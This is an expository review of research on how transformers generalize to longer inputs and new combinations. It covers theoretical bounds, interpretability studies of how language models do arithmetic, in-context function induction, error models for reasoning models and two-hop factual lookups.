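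Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) had already proved a version of the conjecture in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They considered a series of transformers with increasing limits on input length. The transformer with limit n has to give the right output on every input up to length n/2. From all the transformers that do, a selection procedure picks one that is close to the simplest, by a measure that includes the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision and the size of the weights. They proved that if a single idealized transformer of a suitable kind can perform the task at every length, then beyond some value of n, every transformer in the series is correct up to its full limit.

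The proof works by elimination. The series contains infinitely many transformers, but the simplicity measure limits them to a finite number of algorithms. Each wrong algorithm first makes a mistake at some input length. Once the training inputs are long enough to expose all those mistakes, only correct algorithms remain.

This is the clearest argument that training on growing lengths should lead to one reusable algorithm, but it relies on strong assumptions. The transformers must fit every possible short input perfectly, and ordinary training doesn't explicitly minimize this measure of simplicity. The theorem also requires positions to affect the computation only through their distance from each other, so that the model runs the same algorithm wherever a problem starts in its input. That assumes part of what we need to explain to answer Xu's question. The theorem also doesn't give the length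 at which all the wrong algorithms have been ruled out.

The theory predicts failures too. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) notes that a transformer can copy arbitrary strings up to any fixed length, given weights built for that length. But models that learn to copy short strings often fail on longer ones with repeated parts, where the last few tokens are no longer enough to identify the model's place in the string. Long numbers have the same problem because they use only ten digits. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, prove that unique markers can solve this problem, which gives a theoretical reason why letters beside the digits help. The number of unique markers has to grow with the length of the problem.

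### How long must the training examples be?

A practical guarantee would have to specify how long the training strings must be. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) considered a learner that sees the right answer for every string up to length N, fits them all perfectly, and knows a limit on the size of the C-RASP program behind them. For each size, some finite N is enough to rule out every wrong program, but they proved that no algorithm can calculate such an N for all sizes, even for programs whose counts nest only two deep.

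The proof shows how to turn any polynomial equation into a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if its letter counts solve the equation in whole numbers. Take x² = 61y² + 1, whose smallest solution in positive whole numbers has x = 1,766,319,049. The program for this equation rejects every string of fewer than 1.7 billion letters, so on those strings it behaves just like a program that rejects everything. If an algorithm could calculate a sufficient N, it could also determine whether any given polynomial equation has a solution, by checking all the strings up to that length. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can determine this for every equation.

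The theorem concerns the worst case over all programs of a given size, so it doesn't rule out a guarantee for one particular task such as addition. The same researchers also found a bound for a smaller class of programs, equivalent to transformers that use fixed precision inside attention as well, which is closer to real hardware. For these programs, strings of a length exponential in the program's size are always enough for a guarantee, and sometimes necessary. This bound is computable but seldom practical. If the length doubled with each extra symbol, a program of 50 symbols could need strings of a quadrillion letters.

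Real training data are also only a sample of the possible strings, so Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, ask how many examples a learner needs as well as how long they should be. They assume fixed precision, no position encodings, random strings and an idealized learner that fits all its examples. Their theorem guarantees nothing if every example is shorter than a threshold length C, which depends on the sizes of the target and the learner. With N examples of up to K letters, it limits errors to an amount proportional to 1/(N × a), where a is the chance of getting at least C successes in K tries. For a two-letter alphabet, each try has a one-in-two chance of success.

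Suppose C is 10. The chance of ten heads in ten tosses is 1 in 1,024, but the chance of at least ten heads in 20 tosses is 59%. Doubling the length of the examples therefore improves the guarantee as much as using 600 times as many examples. Making them even longer adds little.

Some errors in carrying show up only in long sums. In a six-digit sum, a carry can pass through at most five further columns, so a network that lost track of carries after five columns would make no mistakes on six-digit sums, however many it was given.

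### Trained models just beyond their range

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (October 2026), Barman, Naim and Asher measured how far beyond their training lengths several models could add numbers. The test was part of an argument, based on the philosopher Saul Kripke, that a finite set of examples doesn't determine a rule. They further trained each existing language model on 50,000 sums and counted only fully correct answers. Results are averages over three runs, with 2,000 test sums in each range.

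The experiments tested plain text alone and three kinds of help. The first, the column-state version, gives the model each number's digits already sorted into columns, and a separate decoder writes the answer starting from the ones digit. The second keeps the text but adds numerical features and extra training on properties such as carries. The third uses Abacus-style positions.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Input | Within range | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
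|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 small** | 6 digits | Plain text | 30.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **GPT-2 small** | 6 digits | Column states | 99.5% | 58.3% | 1.4% |
| **Qwen3-0.6B** | 20 digits | Plain text | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Qwen3-0.6B** | 20 digits | Numerical features | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| **Qwen3-0.6B** | 20 digits | Abacus-style | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| **Lucie-7B** | 30 digits | Numerical features | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

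The column-state version lines up the digits for the model, but the model still fails on numbers three or four digits longer. This may be because each column has its own position code, and training on six-digit numbers gives the model little or no practice with the later codes. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their test combines two abilities, representing longer numbers and applying the addition procedure to them. So the failure doesn't show that the model had no column rule.

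The Abacus-style model did best at the longest lengths, but it still did much worse than the models of McLeish and colleagues, which remained accurate at 100 digits. Those models were trained from scratch on 400 times as many examples. The two studies don't show which difference matters most.

Barman and colleagues also gave larger models a written addition procedure and asked them to record every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 out of 100 five-digit sums right, but 39 out of 100 with 35 digits. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit answers came with a fully correct record, so most of the correct answers aren't evidence that the model followed the procedure. All of these models are far smaller than current frontier systems, so their failures don't establish limits for those systems.

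### An adder written into the weights

A small transformer may fail on long sums because its architecture can't represent a better method or because training didn't find one. Rivadeneira Quintero distinguished between these possibilities in *Don't Train It, Write It* (November 2026) by having an AI agent, Claude Code, write an addition algorithm into two small Qwen2.5 models. The agent added attention heads and MLP units to the existing layers and computed their weights directly, without training on sums.

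The agent could run the models only on numbers of up to 12 digits, but it could ask for overall accuracy scores for longer numbers. For comparison, Rivadeneira Quintero trained the same models on 25,600 sums with LoRA, which adjusts a relatively small set of added weights.

| Method | 1–12 digits | 13–20 digits | 21–30 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent-written adders, all ten sessions** | 100% | 100% | 100% |
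| **LoRA, 1.5-billion-weight model** | 91.5% | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| **LoRA, 0.5-billion-weight model** | 81.5% | 18.0% | 0.0% |

LoRA isn't the best way to train a model for longer inputs, so we can't conclude much about training in general from the comparison. The written adders do show that these transformers, with their ordinary rotary encodings, can implement a method that works at 30 digits. However, some of the added parts calculate at higher precision than the rest of the model, and the adder switches on only for one phrasing of the question.

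One of the adders uses 330 MLP units and 90 attention heads in six layers. Some heads first measure how many digits the numbers have. Others use that length to set how far back they read, since the distance grows as the numbers get longer. The next layers identify the columns that create a carry (those that add up to 10 or more) and the columns that pass one on (those that add up to 9). The last layer writes the final digit of the column's total.

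An explicit algorithm did not guarantee correct reading of digits at new positions. An early version from another session scored 14% at 20 digits and 0% at 24, and the agent had to revise it.

The adders write their answers from left to right, so they have to look ahead for carries, but they can do so only over a limited distance. In all ten adders, a run of five to eight columns that each add up to 9 can cause an error, with the exact number depending on the session. Random sums rarely contain such runs, since the chance that any given five columns each add up to 9 is 1 in 100,000. But 555,555,555 + 444,444,445 has eight of them in a row. An adder that got every random 30-digit test sum right could therefore fail on this nine-digit one, even though the agent was free to practise on numbers of that length.

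### A familiar length with an unfamiliar digit

Numbers longer than any seen in training put familiar digits in new positions. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (June 2026) instead kept the problems short and held out the number zero. They trained GPT-2-size models on 10,000 additions and subtractions of two to four single-digit numbers. Zero never appeared as one of those numbers or as the whole answer, though the symbol 0 did occur in answers such as 10. After this training, none of the models could solve problems with zero.

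The models performed much better when the researchers held out a digit from the middle of the range in the same way. Digits closer to either end were harder, and nine was also hard. In base 8, zero and seven were the hardest, so nine seems to be hard because it is at the end of the range. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the models fill in a missing digit from its neighbours. As initial evidence, they found that the learned vectors for held-out middle digits resembled those of more other digits than the vectors for zero and nine did.

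Two models with a billion weights also failed on zero, but those are small by current standards. A few training problems containing zero made a large difference. With 64 among the 10,000 training problems, a GPT-2-size model first trained on ordinary text, with most numerals and mathematical symbols removed, solved over 60% of the zero problems. With 1,024, it solved over 90%. A model without that earlier training on text needed about twice as many problems containing zero to do equally well.

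## Arithmetic in language models: several partial methods, reused widely

The modular addition networks were trained only on that task, and most of the models in the experiments on longer sums were trained specifically on such sums. An ordinary language model picks up arithmetic from web pages, books and code, because arithmetic helps a little with predicting the next token. It might learn one algorithm that covers every sum, but a mixture of methods that each handle some sums would also improve its predictions.

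In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". They first trained a more readable network to imitate the model's MLP blocks. This network's units, called features, often respond to one recognizable thing, such as a number ending in 9. They then worked out which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. Another path finds the last digit. Features for a final 6 and a final 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates one for sums ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model doesn't need to carry a 1 into the tens column, because the size estimate already includes it.

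The last-digit path works like the addition table that children memorize. It needs a separate step for combinations such as 6 and 9 because a single unit only adds up its inputs and responds if the total is high enough. Suppose one unit had to detect sums of 5 directly from the two digits. It would have to respond to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but not to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Both pairs of sums contain the same digits in the same places, so the unit's two input totals add up to the same amount for each pair. If both totals in the first pair are above the threshold, at least one in the second pair must be too, and the unit would respond to a wrong sum.

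Because the imitation network is imperfect, the researchers also tested these paths in the model itself. When they suppressed the feature for a final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 but kept the right tens digit. Suppressing the size features left the last-digit path mostly intact. However, suppressing the feature for a final 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6, so the account isn't exact.

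When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method, including carrying the 1. It presumably learned to explain addition from the explanations people write, and separately learned to add.

### Addition without a plus sign

The feature for 6 and 9 also responds to texts that don't look like sums. One was a table of astronomical observations in which the earlier observations had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the latest had started at minute 6, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

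The model can also use a sum without outputting it. For example, it completes "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 push it towards answering 9, but when the text shows that a multiplication follows, they also activate features that use 9 as an intermediate result.

These cases fit Mark Xu's suggestion that a model handles a new input by abstracting from it and applying a form of reasoning it already has. The citation case is the best evidence, since changing the addition feature changed the year as expected. But the model first has to recognize that the text calls for a sum and find the two numbers, and the researchers left open how it does this across such different texts.

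### Many rules or one rotation?

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*) had already described something similar in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They argued that these models rely on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each favour certain answers.

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" used activation patching to find a circuit in Llama3-8B for the four basic operations. A few attention heads copy information about the numbers to the last position, where MLP blocks produce the answer. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.96. In the later MLP blocks, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for correct answers.

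Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For the problem 226 − 68, one of them responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to properties such as an even first number. No single neuron picks out the answer, 158, but many of them each raise its logit slightly.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule, but this figure depends on types they chose by eye and on a fairly loose standard for a match. Ablation gives stronger evidence. Switching off neurons whose rules applied to a given problem lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the relevant problems by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, so the model often had enough other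 rules to reach the answer.

They also examined Pythia-6.9B at several stages of training. The rules already explained most of its arithmetic at the earliest checkpoint that could do arithmetic well, and more rules formed as training continued. They found no sign of a switch like the one in modular addition, where a formula replaced a memorized table.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached a different conclusion about two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They argued that both models, as well as Llama3.1-8B, use the clock method from modular addition. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J was right 80.5% of the time, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

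In GPT-J, they found that the internal values for a number combine a straight line, which tracks its size, with circles on which numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. They call this shape a helix. If the model adds the angles for 36 and 59 on each circle, it gets:

| Steps per turn | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, less full turns | Answers at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd numbers |
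| **5** | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiples of 5 |
| **10** | 216° | 324° | 180° | Numbers ending in 5 |
| **100** | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, 195 and so on |

On the circle of 100, 94 and 96 are only 3.6° away from 95, so the smaller circles help separate them. The straight line distinguishes 95 from 195.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by activation patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum with one number changed, then inserted internal values for the original number. Inserting the real values raised the original answer's logit by up to 8.34. Values calculated from the helix raised it by up to 7.21, and values from a polynomial by only 3.09. In later layers, the values at the last position also fit a helix for the sum. MLP blocks 14 to 18 seem to build this helix, and blocks 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

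"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" could not isolate the step that combines the two helices into one, which would show whether the model uses the clock's multiplication. The paper also allows that the clock may be one of several methods working together. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models.

Much of the evidence fits both accounts. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a simple rule, and its response also forms a wave that repeats every ten steps. A neuron that responds to a range of answers can resemble one crest of a slower wave. The Anthropic researchers noticed the same overlap in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although some of the features they found, such as one for sums starting with 95, can't be described as waves.

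The accounts conflict over how the model combines its two numbers. The clock method uses one calculation for every pair, while a bag of heuristics uses separately learned rules for different groups of pairs. The helix for the sum is consistent with both, because many separate rules could jointly produce it. The simple patterns of individual neurons are also consistent with both, because units in a clock network also respond to regularly spaced groups of numbers. The existing evidence is stronger for circular representations than for a single formula for combining them.

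The school method is a third possibility. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a particular fact from a model's internal values, on each layer of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. Probes for the carries and for the whole sum both became almost perfectly accurate by about layer 19, so the results don't show that the model computes the carries before it completes the sum, as the school method requires. A probe also shows only that the information is present. The model might represent a carry without using it, and the carries can be worked out afterwards from the two numbers and their sum.

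### How narrow rules can cover new sums

A collection of narrow rules can work on a pair of numbers missing from training, because the model may have learned every rule that applies to that pair from other pairs.

Suppose a model rounds two numbers below 100 to the nearest multiple of 5 and adds the results. Each rounding is off by at most 2, so the estimate is off by at most 4. Different numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so the estimate and the correct last digit together leave only one possible answer. Each number has 21 possible rounded values, which gives 441 combinations, and the last digits have 100 combinations. A model could therefore cover all 10,000 sums with 541 memorized facts. It could learn from 16 + 29 or 76 + 9 that a final 6 and a final 9 give a final 5, then use this for 36 + 59.

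This collection would stop working at 100, because it has no size estimates for larger numbers. Its last digits would still be right, so it might answer 136 + 259 with a number that ends in 5 but is too large or too small. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's internal values change abruptly at 100, so it does seem to treat larger numbers differently. A model that applied the school method should still work above 100, provided it could find the right digits.

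Errors within the familiar range should also differ. A network that never carries gets every sum with a carry wrong. In a bag of heuristics, a rule may fail on one problem but work on similar ones, so the errors should be more scattered. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers from Llama3-8B. The problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, but the total contribution of these neurons to the right answer was slightly smaller. The rules seem to have been present but too weak on those problems.

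The school method also uses a memorized table, but it applies the same table to every column. A model with one table for last digits and another for approximate sizes gets some of the benefit of shared rules, but it has no procedure to repeat for longer numbers.

### When 3 + 3 is 7

A model sometimes has to combine familiar arithmetic with a new rule given in the prompt. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) tested this by giving six models examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, then asking for 3 + 3. The expected answer is 7, the ordinary sum plus one. All six models learned the task to some extent and improved with more examples. Gemma-2 9B reached 86% accuracy with 16 examples.

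Ye and colleagues studied Gemma-2 9B with path patching, a version of activation patching that changes only the information passing between chosen parts. They identified three groups of attention heads and proposed that these work as follows:

- After "1+1=", the model has already prepared the answer 2. When the text gives 3 instead, heads at that position look back at the equals sign and record the difference.
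- At the last equals sign, other heads look back at the answers in the examples and bring forward the instruction to add one. The researchers call these function induction heads.
- In the last two layers, four more heads help to combine this instruction with the ordinary sum.

Ye and colleagues tested the function induction heads by replacing the outputs of six of them with the outputs the same heads produced on ordinary addition. Accuracy on the altered task fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect. So the model seems to still do its usual addition and then apply the change.

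Even adding one involves several attention heads. One head makes the number after the ordinary answer more likely, another makes the ordinary answer itself less likely, and a third makes all larger digits more likely. Adding the combined outputs of nine such heads to a prompt that only required the model to repeat a digit pushed the model towards the next digit.

The same six heads also contribute to other tasks. Ye and colleagues tested sums with two added, letters shifted two places along the alphabet (a Caesar cipher), multiple-choice questions with every answer shifted along by one letter, and addition in base 8. Replacing the heads' outputs substantially lowered accuracy on all four. Some accuracy remained on the ciphers and the multiple-choice questions, so other parts of the model must contribute to those tasks. They found similar groups of heads in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral-v0.1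 7B, though two of the heads in Mistral gave weaker signals. They acknowledge that their circuit for Gemma-2 doesn't fully meet the usual tests of faithfulness and completeness.

Base 8 shows that a model can reuse a mechanism where it doesn't belong. In base 8, a column carries when it reaches 8 instead of 10. The researchers suggest that the model adds as if the numbers were decimal, then sometimes adjusts the result by 2. They gave it 100 problems of each of these types:

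| Total of the last digits | Example in base 8 | Decimal-style answer | Correctly adjusted or left alone | Left as decimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7 or less** | 60 + 16 = 76 | 76 | 93 | 93 |
| **8 or 9** | 13 + 35 = 50 | 48 | 16 | 68 |
| **10 or more** | 25 + 16 = 43 | 41 | 14 | 83 |

Adding 2 would correct both wrong decimal answers here. The model can make this adjustment, but it rarely detects when it is needed. The model gave the decimal answer to all 300 problems when the six heads' outputs were replaced.

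Overall accuracy can hide this shortcut, because a model could get many base-8 sums right with a method meant for base 10. Sums without carries have the same answer in both bases, and 36 of the 64 possible pairs of last digits in base 8 add up to 7 or less, so they produce no carry.

### A formula for errors

The methods described so far run within a single pass through the model, or a few passes when the answer has several tokens. Many newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which lets them follow longer procedures. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) examined whether these models' errors follow a regular pattern as problems get longer. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks, using about 200,000 prompts.

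They assume that a model follows a correct procedure, but that its attention is slightly off at every step. These small errors accumulate, and the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. For a problem of length c, their formula for accuracy is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here r is related to the amount of noise per token, and q is roughly the number of plausible ways to go wrong. The gamma functions γ and Γ give the probability that the accumulated error stays below the threshold. If q is 2, the formula simplifies to

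a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

For example, with r = 0.0001, accuracy would be 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. Accuracy can fall with length even though the method stays the same, as in the copying task with rotary encodings.

The formula fitted most of the results well. On plain addition, it matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro used different algorithms for numbers of different lengths. The formula assumes that r and q are the same at every length. They could change if the model switched methods, and then no single curve would fit.

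To test this, they told the models to split each number into a list of digits and gave them a specific procedure for combining the lists. They avoided the word "addition" so as not to trigger a method the models had already learned. The formula then fitted all three models, including Pro.

This supports their explanation only indirectly. The new prompt also made the models write out every intermediate step, which could have made their errors more regular for other reasons. The formula rests on several other assumptions, including one about how errors are distributed, and any of these might have failed for Pro. A smooth curve also doesn't show that a model used one algorithm throughout. Raju and Netrapalli measured final answers and did not examine the computation inside the models.

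They did use their theory to improve a prompt. If errors come from attending to the wrong digits, labelling each digit with its place should help, much as letters beside the digits can help small transformers add. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to write numbers as polynomials before multiplying them, so that each digit came with a power of x. With this prompt, Flash did better than Pro did with an ordinary one.

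### The same numbers in different models

Models with different training often represent numbers in similar ways. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. They took the vectors each model assigns to number tokens before further processing and broke them down into waves of different frequencies. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight models.

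Similar patterns persist inside the models. Štefánik and colleagues trained probes to read numbers from ordinary text about subjects such as medicine and cooking. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained on one layer usually worked on the others, except for the first and last. Probes trained on ordinary text also worked on bare arithmetic, but probes trained on bare arithmetic did much worse on ordinary text. The results of Nikankin and colleagues and of Kantamneni and Tegmark come from short arithmetic prompts, so they may not extend to ordinary text.

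In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) asked whether Gemma4-12B-it represents a result the same way regardless of how it computes it. They gave the model additions and subtractions, as text or as images, in which different problems had the same answer, such as 17 + 35 and 91 − 39. Near the end of the model, they found 22 directions in its internal values that largely control the answer. Copying the values along these directions from one problem to a second usually made the model answer the second problem with the first problem's result.

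The directions for addition and subtraction were largely interchangeable within the same format, where using one operation's directions for the other kept 77.3% of the effect. Transferring directions between text and images for the same operation kept only 53.2%, but a single rotation and rescaling raised this to 91.4%. The model arranges numbers in much the same pattern for text and images, but the two patterns are oriented differently.

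The similarity could just reflect the digit that the model is about to write. To check this, Juan and colleagues separated out 13 directions that have almost no effect on that digit. When they changed the number stored there but kept its first digit, the model wrote the same first digit and then switched to the new second digit in 77.6% of cases. So these directions hold more of the answer than the next token requires. They found a similar division in Ministral-3-14B.

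The circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark emphasized were less important in Gemma4-12B-it. The 11 most wave-like directions produced 23% of the full effect, compared with 84% in Llama3.1-8B. So even if Llama3.1-8B uses the clock method, Gemma4-12B-it may not.

Two calculations can also represent numbers in the same way but use different methods. The clock and pizza networks both place numbers on circles, but combine those numbers differently. In Gemma4-12B-it, Juan and colleagues measured the result at layer 43 of 48, after much of the calculation was over, so two separate mechanisms could have written their results there in the same format.

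Yan's probes have a similar limitation. A probe trained to read the hundreds digit of sums in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct was also over 80% accurate at its best layer for multiplication and 60 to 70% accurate for subtraction, compared with 10% for guessing on either task. This suggests that the model stores the digits of different results in partly similar ways, but not that it uses the same parts to add and multiply. To show that two tasks share a mechanism, researchers have to change the part that does the calculation and check that both answers change as expected. The Anthropic researchers did this with the *Polymer* citation.

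## Two-step lookups: which new combinations does the old mechanism reach?

Arithmetic has regularities that a model can exploit, such as the repeating last digits of sums, but facts about people and places have far fewer. Nothing in the song "Imagine" implies that its performer came from Liverpool, so a model that hasn't memorized the answer has to get from the song to John Lennon, then from Lennon to Liverpool. Researchers call a question that takes two such steps a two-hop question. They can invent thousands of facts, train a model on some combinations of them, and test which of the other combinations it can handle.

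Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, write the task as

t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

Here x₁ could be "Imagine", x₂ "performer" and x₃ "birth city". The first function, f₁, returns the intermediate result, Lennon. The second function, f₂, turns Lennon and "birth city" into the answer t, Liverpool.

Suppose a learner sees only complete questions with their answers, and nothing tells it that Lennon is the link:

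| Start of the question | Birth city | Birth year | Second wife |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Performer of "Imagine"** | Liverpool | 1940 | Yoko Ono |
| **Author of *In His Own Write*** | Liverpool | 1940 | ? |
| **Performer of "Maybe I'm Amazed"** | Liverpool | 1942 | ? |

The first two rows agree wherever the learner can compare them, so it can treat them as interchangeable and fill in Yoko Ono in the second row. It shouldn't do this for Paul McCartney in the third row, because the birth years differ. But if training had included only McCartney's birth city, a learner that needed just one match would have filled in Lennon's wife as McCartney's.

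Mark Xu suggested that models handle new inputs by abstracting from them. Swapping fragments is a simple form of abstraction, because the learner ignores how a question identifies Lennon and keeps only what follows from it. To make this measurable, Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally k-equivalent if both appear in at least k of the same contexts in the training data and the answers match in every context they share. In the table, the first two rows are 2-equivalent.

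They then define a substitution graph, which has a point for every possible input and a line between two inputs if swapping equivalent fragments turns one into the other. The coverage of a training set is its own inputs plus every input that a chain of swaps connects to them. For example, "performer of 'Woman'" might share no contexts with "performer of 'Imagine'", but both might share contexts with "author of *In His Own Write*". The learner would then reach Yoko Ono in two swaps.

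Coverage depends only on the data and the chosen k, so researchers can calculate it before training and use it to predict which new inputs a model can handle by this method.

### Coverage in a trained network

Chang and colleagues tested the prediction with 50 tokens and two functions with randomly chosen values. Each function had 2,500 possible pairs of inputs, and they allowed 70% of these to appear in training. From the roughly 61,000 questions that used only permitted pairs, they drew 10,000 to train an eight-layer GPT-2 model. One test set contained new questions whose separate steps had all occurred in training, and another contained questions with at least one step that had not.

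With only 5,000 training examples, a learner that generalizes from a single match could have answered every question in the first test set. The real network needed more evidence. With 10,000 examples, it soon learned the questions that were still covered at high values of k, but those covered only at low values improved much later in the 50,000 passes through the data.

Outside coverage, accuracy stayed at about 1 in 50, the level of guessing, because no learner could work out a missing entry in a random table. The result inside coverage is more informative. Accuracy there varied with the number of shared contexts, even though all of those questions were new and came from the same source.

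At the network's third layer, fragments with the same intermediate result had similar internal vectors, and the more contexts the fragments shared, the more similar their vectors were. Fragments outside coverage did not cluster this way. Patching confirmed that the clustered vectors affected the answer. The network had therefore learned something like a concept of the intermediate result, even though the result was never named in training.

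How many examples does this take? For n tokens and N training examples, Chang and colleagues proved that a learner that generalizes throughout its k-coverage can answer all the new questions of the first kind, with high probability, once N reaches roughly

n^c, where c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

This ignores logarithmic factors and applies when n is large. For k of 2 or more, they also proved that smaller training sets (of at least n² examples) are not enough for some tasks.

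A rough calculation explains the exponent. There are n² fragments, and about n of them lead to each intermediate result. If each of the n³ possible inputs has a chance p = N/n³ of being in the training set, two fragments share about np² contexts on average. While that number is small, the chance that they share at least k contexts is roughly (np²)^k. Each fragment has about n possible partners, so it matches one of them on average when n(np²)^k reaches 1. Solving this for N gives the exponent above.

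If k is 2, doubling the number of tokens multiplies the necessary examples by almost 5, while the number of possible questions grows eightfold. The measured exponents were 2.13, 2.26 and 2.28 for models with 68 million, 96 million and 1.5 billion weights. This agreement is a fairly weak test of the theory, because nobody knows which k describes a real network and the predicted exponent could be anything from 2 up to 2.5. But the larger models clearly still needed more examples as the number of tokens grew.

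### When one input matters twice

Swapping fails if part of a fragment also affects the second step directly. For example, in the question "How old did the US president turn in 1935?", the office and the year lead to Franklin Roosevelt, and the answer is 53. For 1943 they lead to Roosevelt again, but the answer is 61. A learner can't treat the two fragments as interchangeable, because the year determines both who the president is and how old he turned.

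Chang and colleagues built a random task with this structure. Their GPT-2 model failed to master it under the usual training, even with 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible questions, and a model with 1.5 billion weights did no better. One model reached 96% accuracy after 36,000 passes through the data, but its internal vectors clustered by intermediate result and x₂ together, rather than by intermediate result alone. It was as if the model had a separate Roosevelt for each year, and evidence about one version doesn't automatically carry over to another.

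Chain-of-thought, in which a model writes its intermediate steps, helps with some of this. Training models to output the intermediate result before the answer lowered the exponent for three-step questions from 2.58 to 1.76. The data needed then grew at nearly the same rate for questions with two, three and five steps, because each written step was a single lookup. The task with two paths remained harder. Models improved on it but still made mistakes, and their internal vectors still depended partly on x₂.

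### Three sources of generalization

Real tasks offer more than interchangeable fragments. Chang and colleagues distinguish three sources of generalization, though they don't consider the list complete:

- Functional equivalence, in which fragments that behaved alike in training can replace one another.
- A property of a function, such as commutativity, which lets a learner go from f(a, b) to f(b, a) without having seen the second.
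- A shared operator, in which the same function applies at several places in a task, so that practice at one place helps at the others.

Addition can draw on all three. For the last digit of a sum, 36 and 76 are interchangeable, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's last-digit path seems to use this. Commutativity makes 59 + 36 as easy as 36 + 59 for a model that has learned to use it. The column rule is a shared operator, and Chang and colleagues attribute the ability to add longer numbers to it. Their experiments used two different random functions, which left functional equivalence as the main way to generalize.

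### New sequences that compute old functions

Those experiments kept the same two functions and changed the inputs. A model might also have to apply familiar functions in a new order. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, using functions that act on short strings of letters, such as sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels, or shifting each letter one place along the alphabet.

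Applying two functions in a new order sometimes gives the same result as the old order. Sorting "cab" gives "abc", and shifting each letter forward by one then gives "bcd". Shifting first gives "dbc", which also sorts to "bcd". Strings containing z can come out differently, because z shifts to a, but most strings without z do not. Pruthi and colleagues call two sequences of functions composition equivalent if they produce the same outputs on a given set of inputs. A model trained to sort and then shift may therefore do well on the reverse order without combining the two functions.

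They first removed this possibility by using six random one-to-one letter substitutions, because different sequences of these almost never compute the same function. Models trained only on final answers scored 0% on new sequences of either two or six functions. Models trained to write each intermediate string scored close to 100%.

With the ordinary string functions, the researchers varied how many test sequences had an equivalent in training. Accuracy on sequences of six functions rose from near zero with no overlap to roughly 80% with full overlap. Gemma-3-1B, a small pretrained model, showed a similar effect after further training.

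The results depend heavily on the definition of overlap. The main experiment counted two sequences as equivalent if they agreed on at least 1% of inputs. With a 95% threshold, models scored 84% even on the test that had no overlap by that definition. Partial matches evidently help a lot, so a benchmark made up entirely of new sequences can still mostly test functions seen in training.

Pruthi and colleagues also measured module coverage, or how well training represents each function in the positions and pairings that occur in the test. Accuracy fell steadily as positions in training and testing diverged, including for models that wrote out their steps. A model that can sort a string may still have trouble if it has never had to sort first. The absolute position encodings that caused trouble with longer sums also made the step-by-step models more sensitive to the change in positions.

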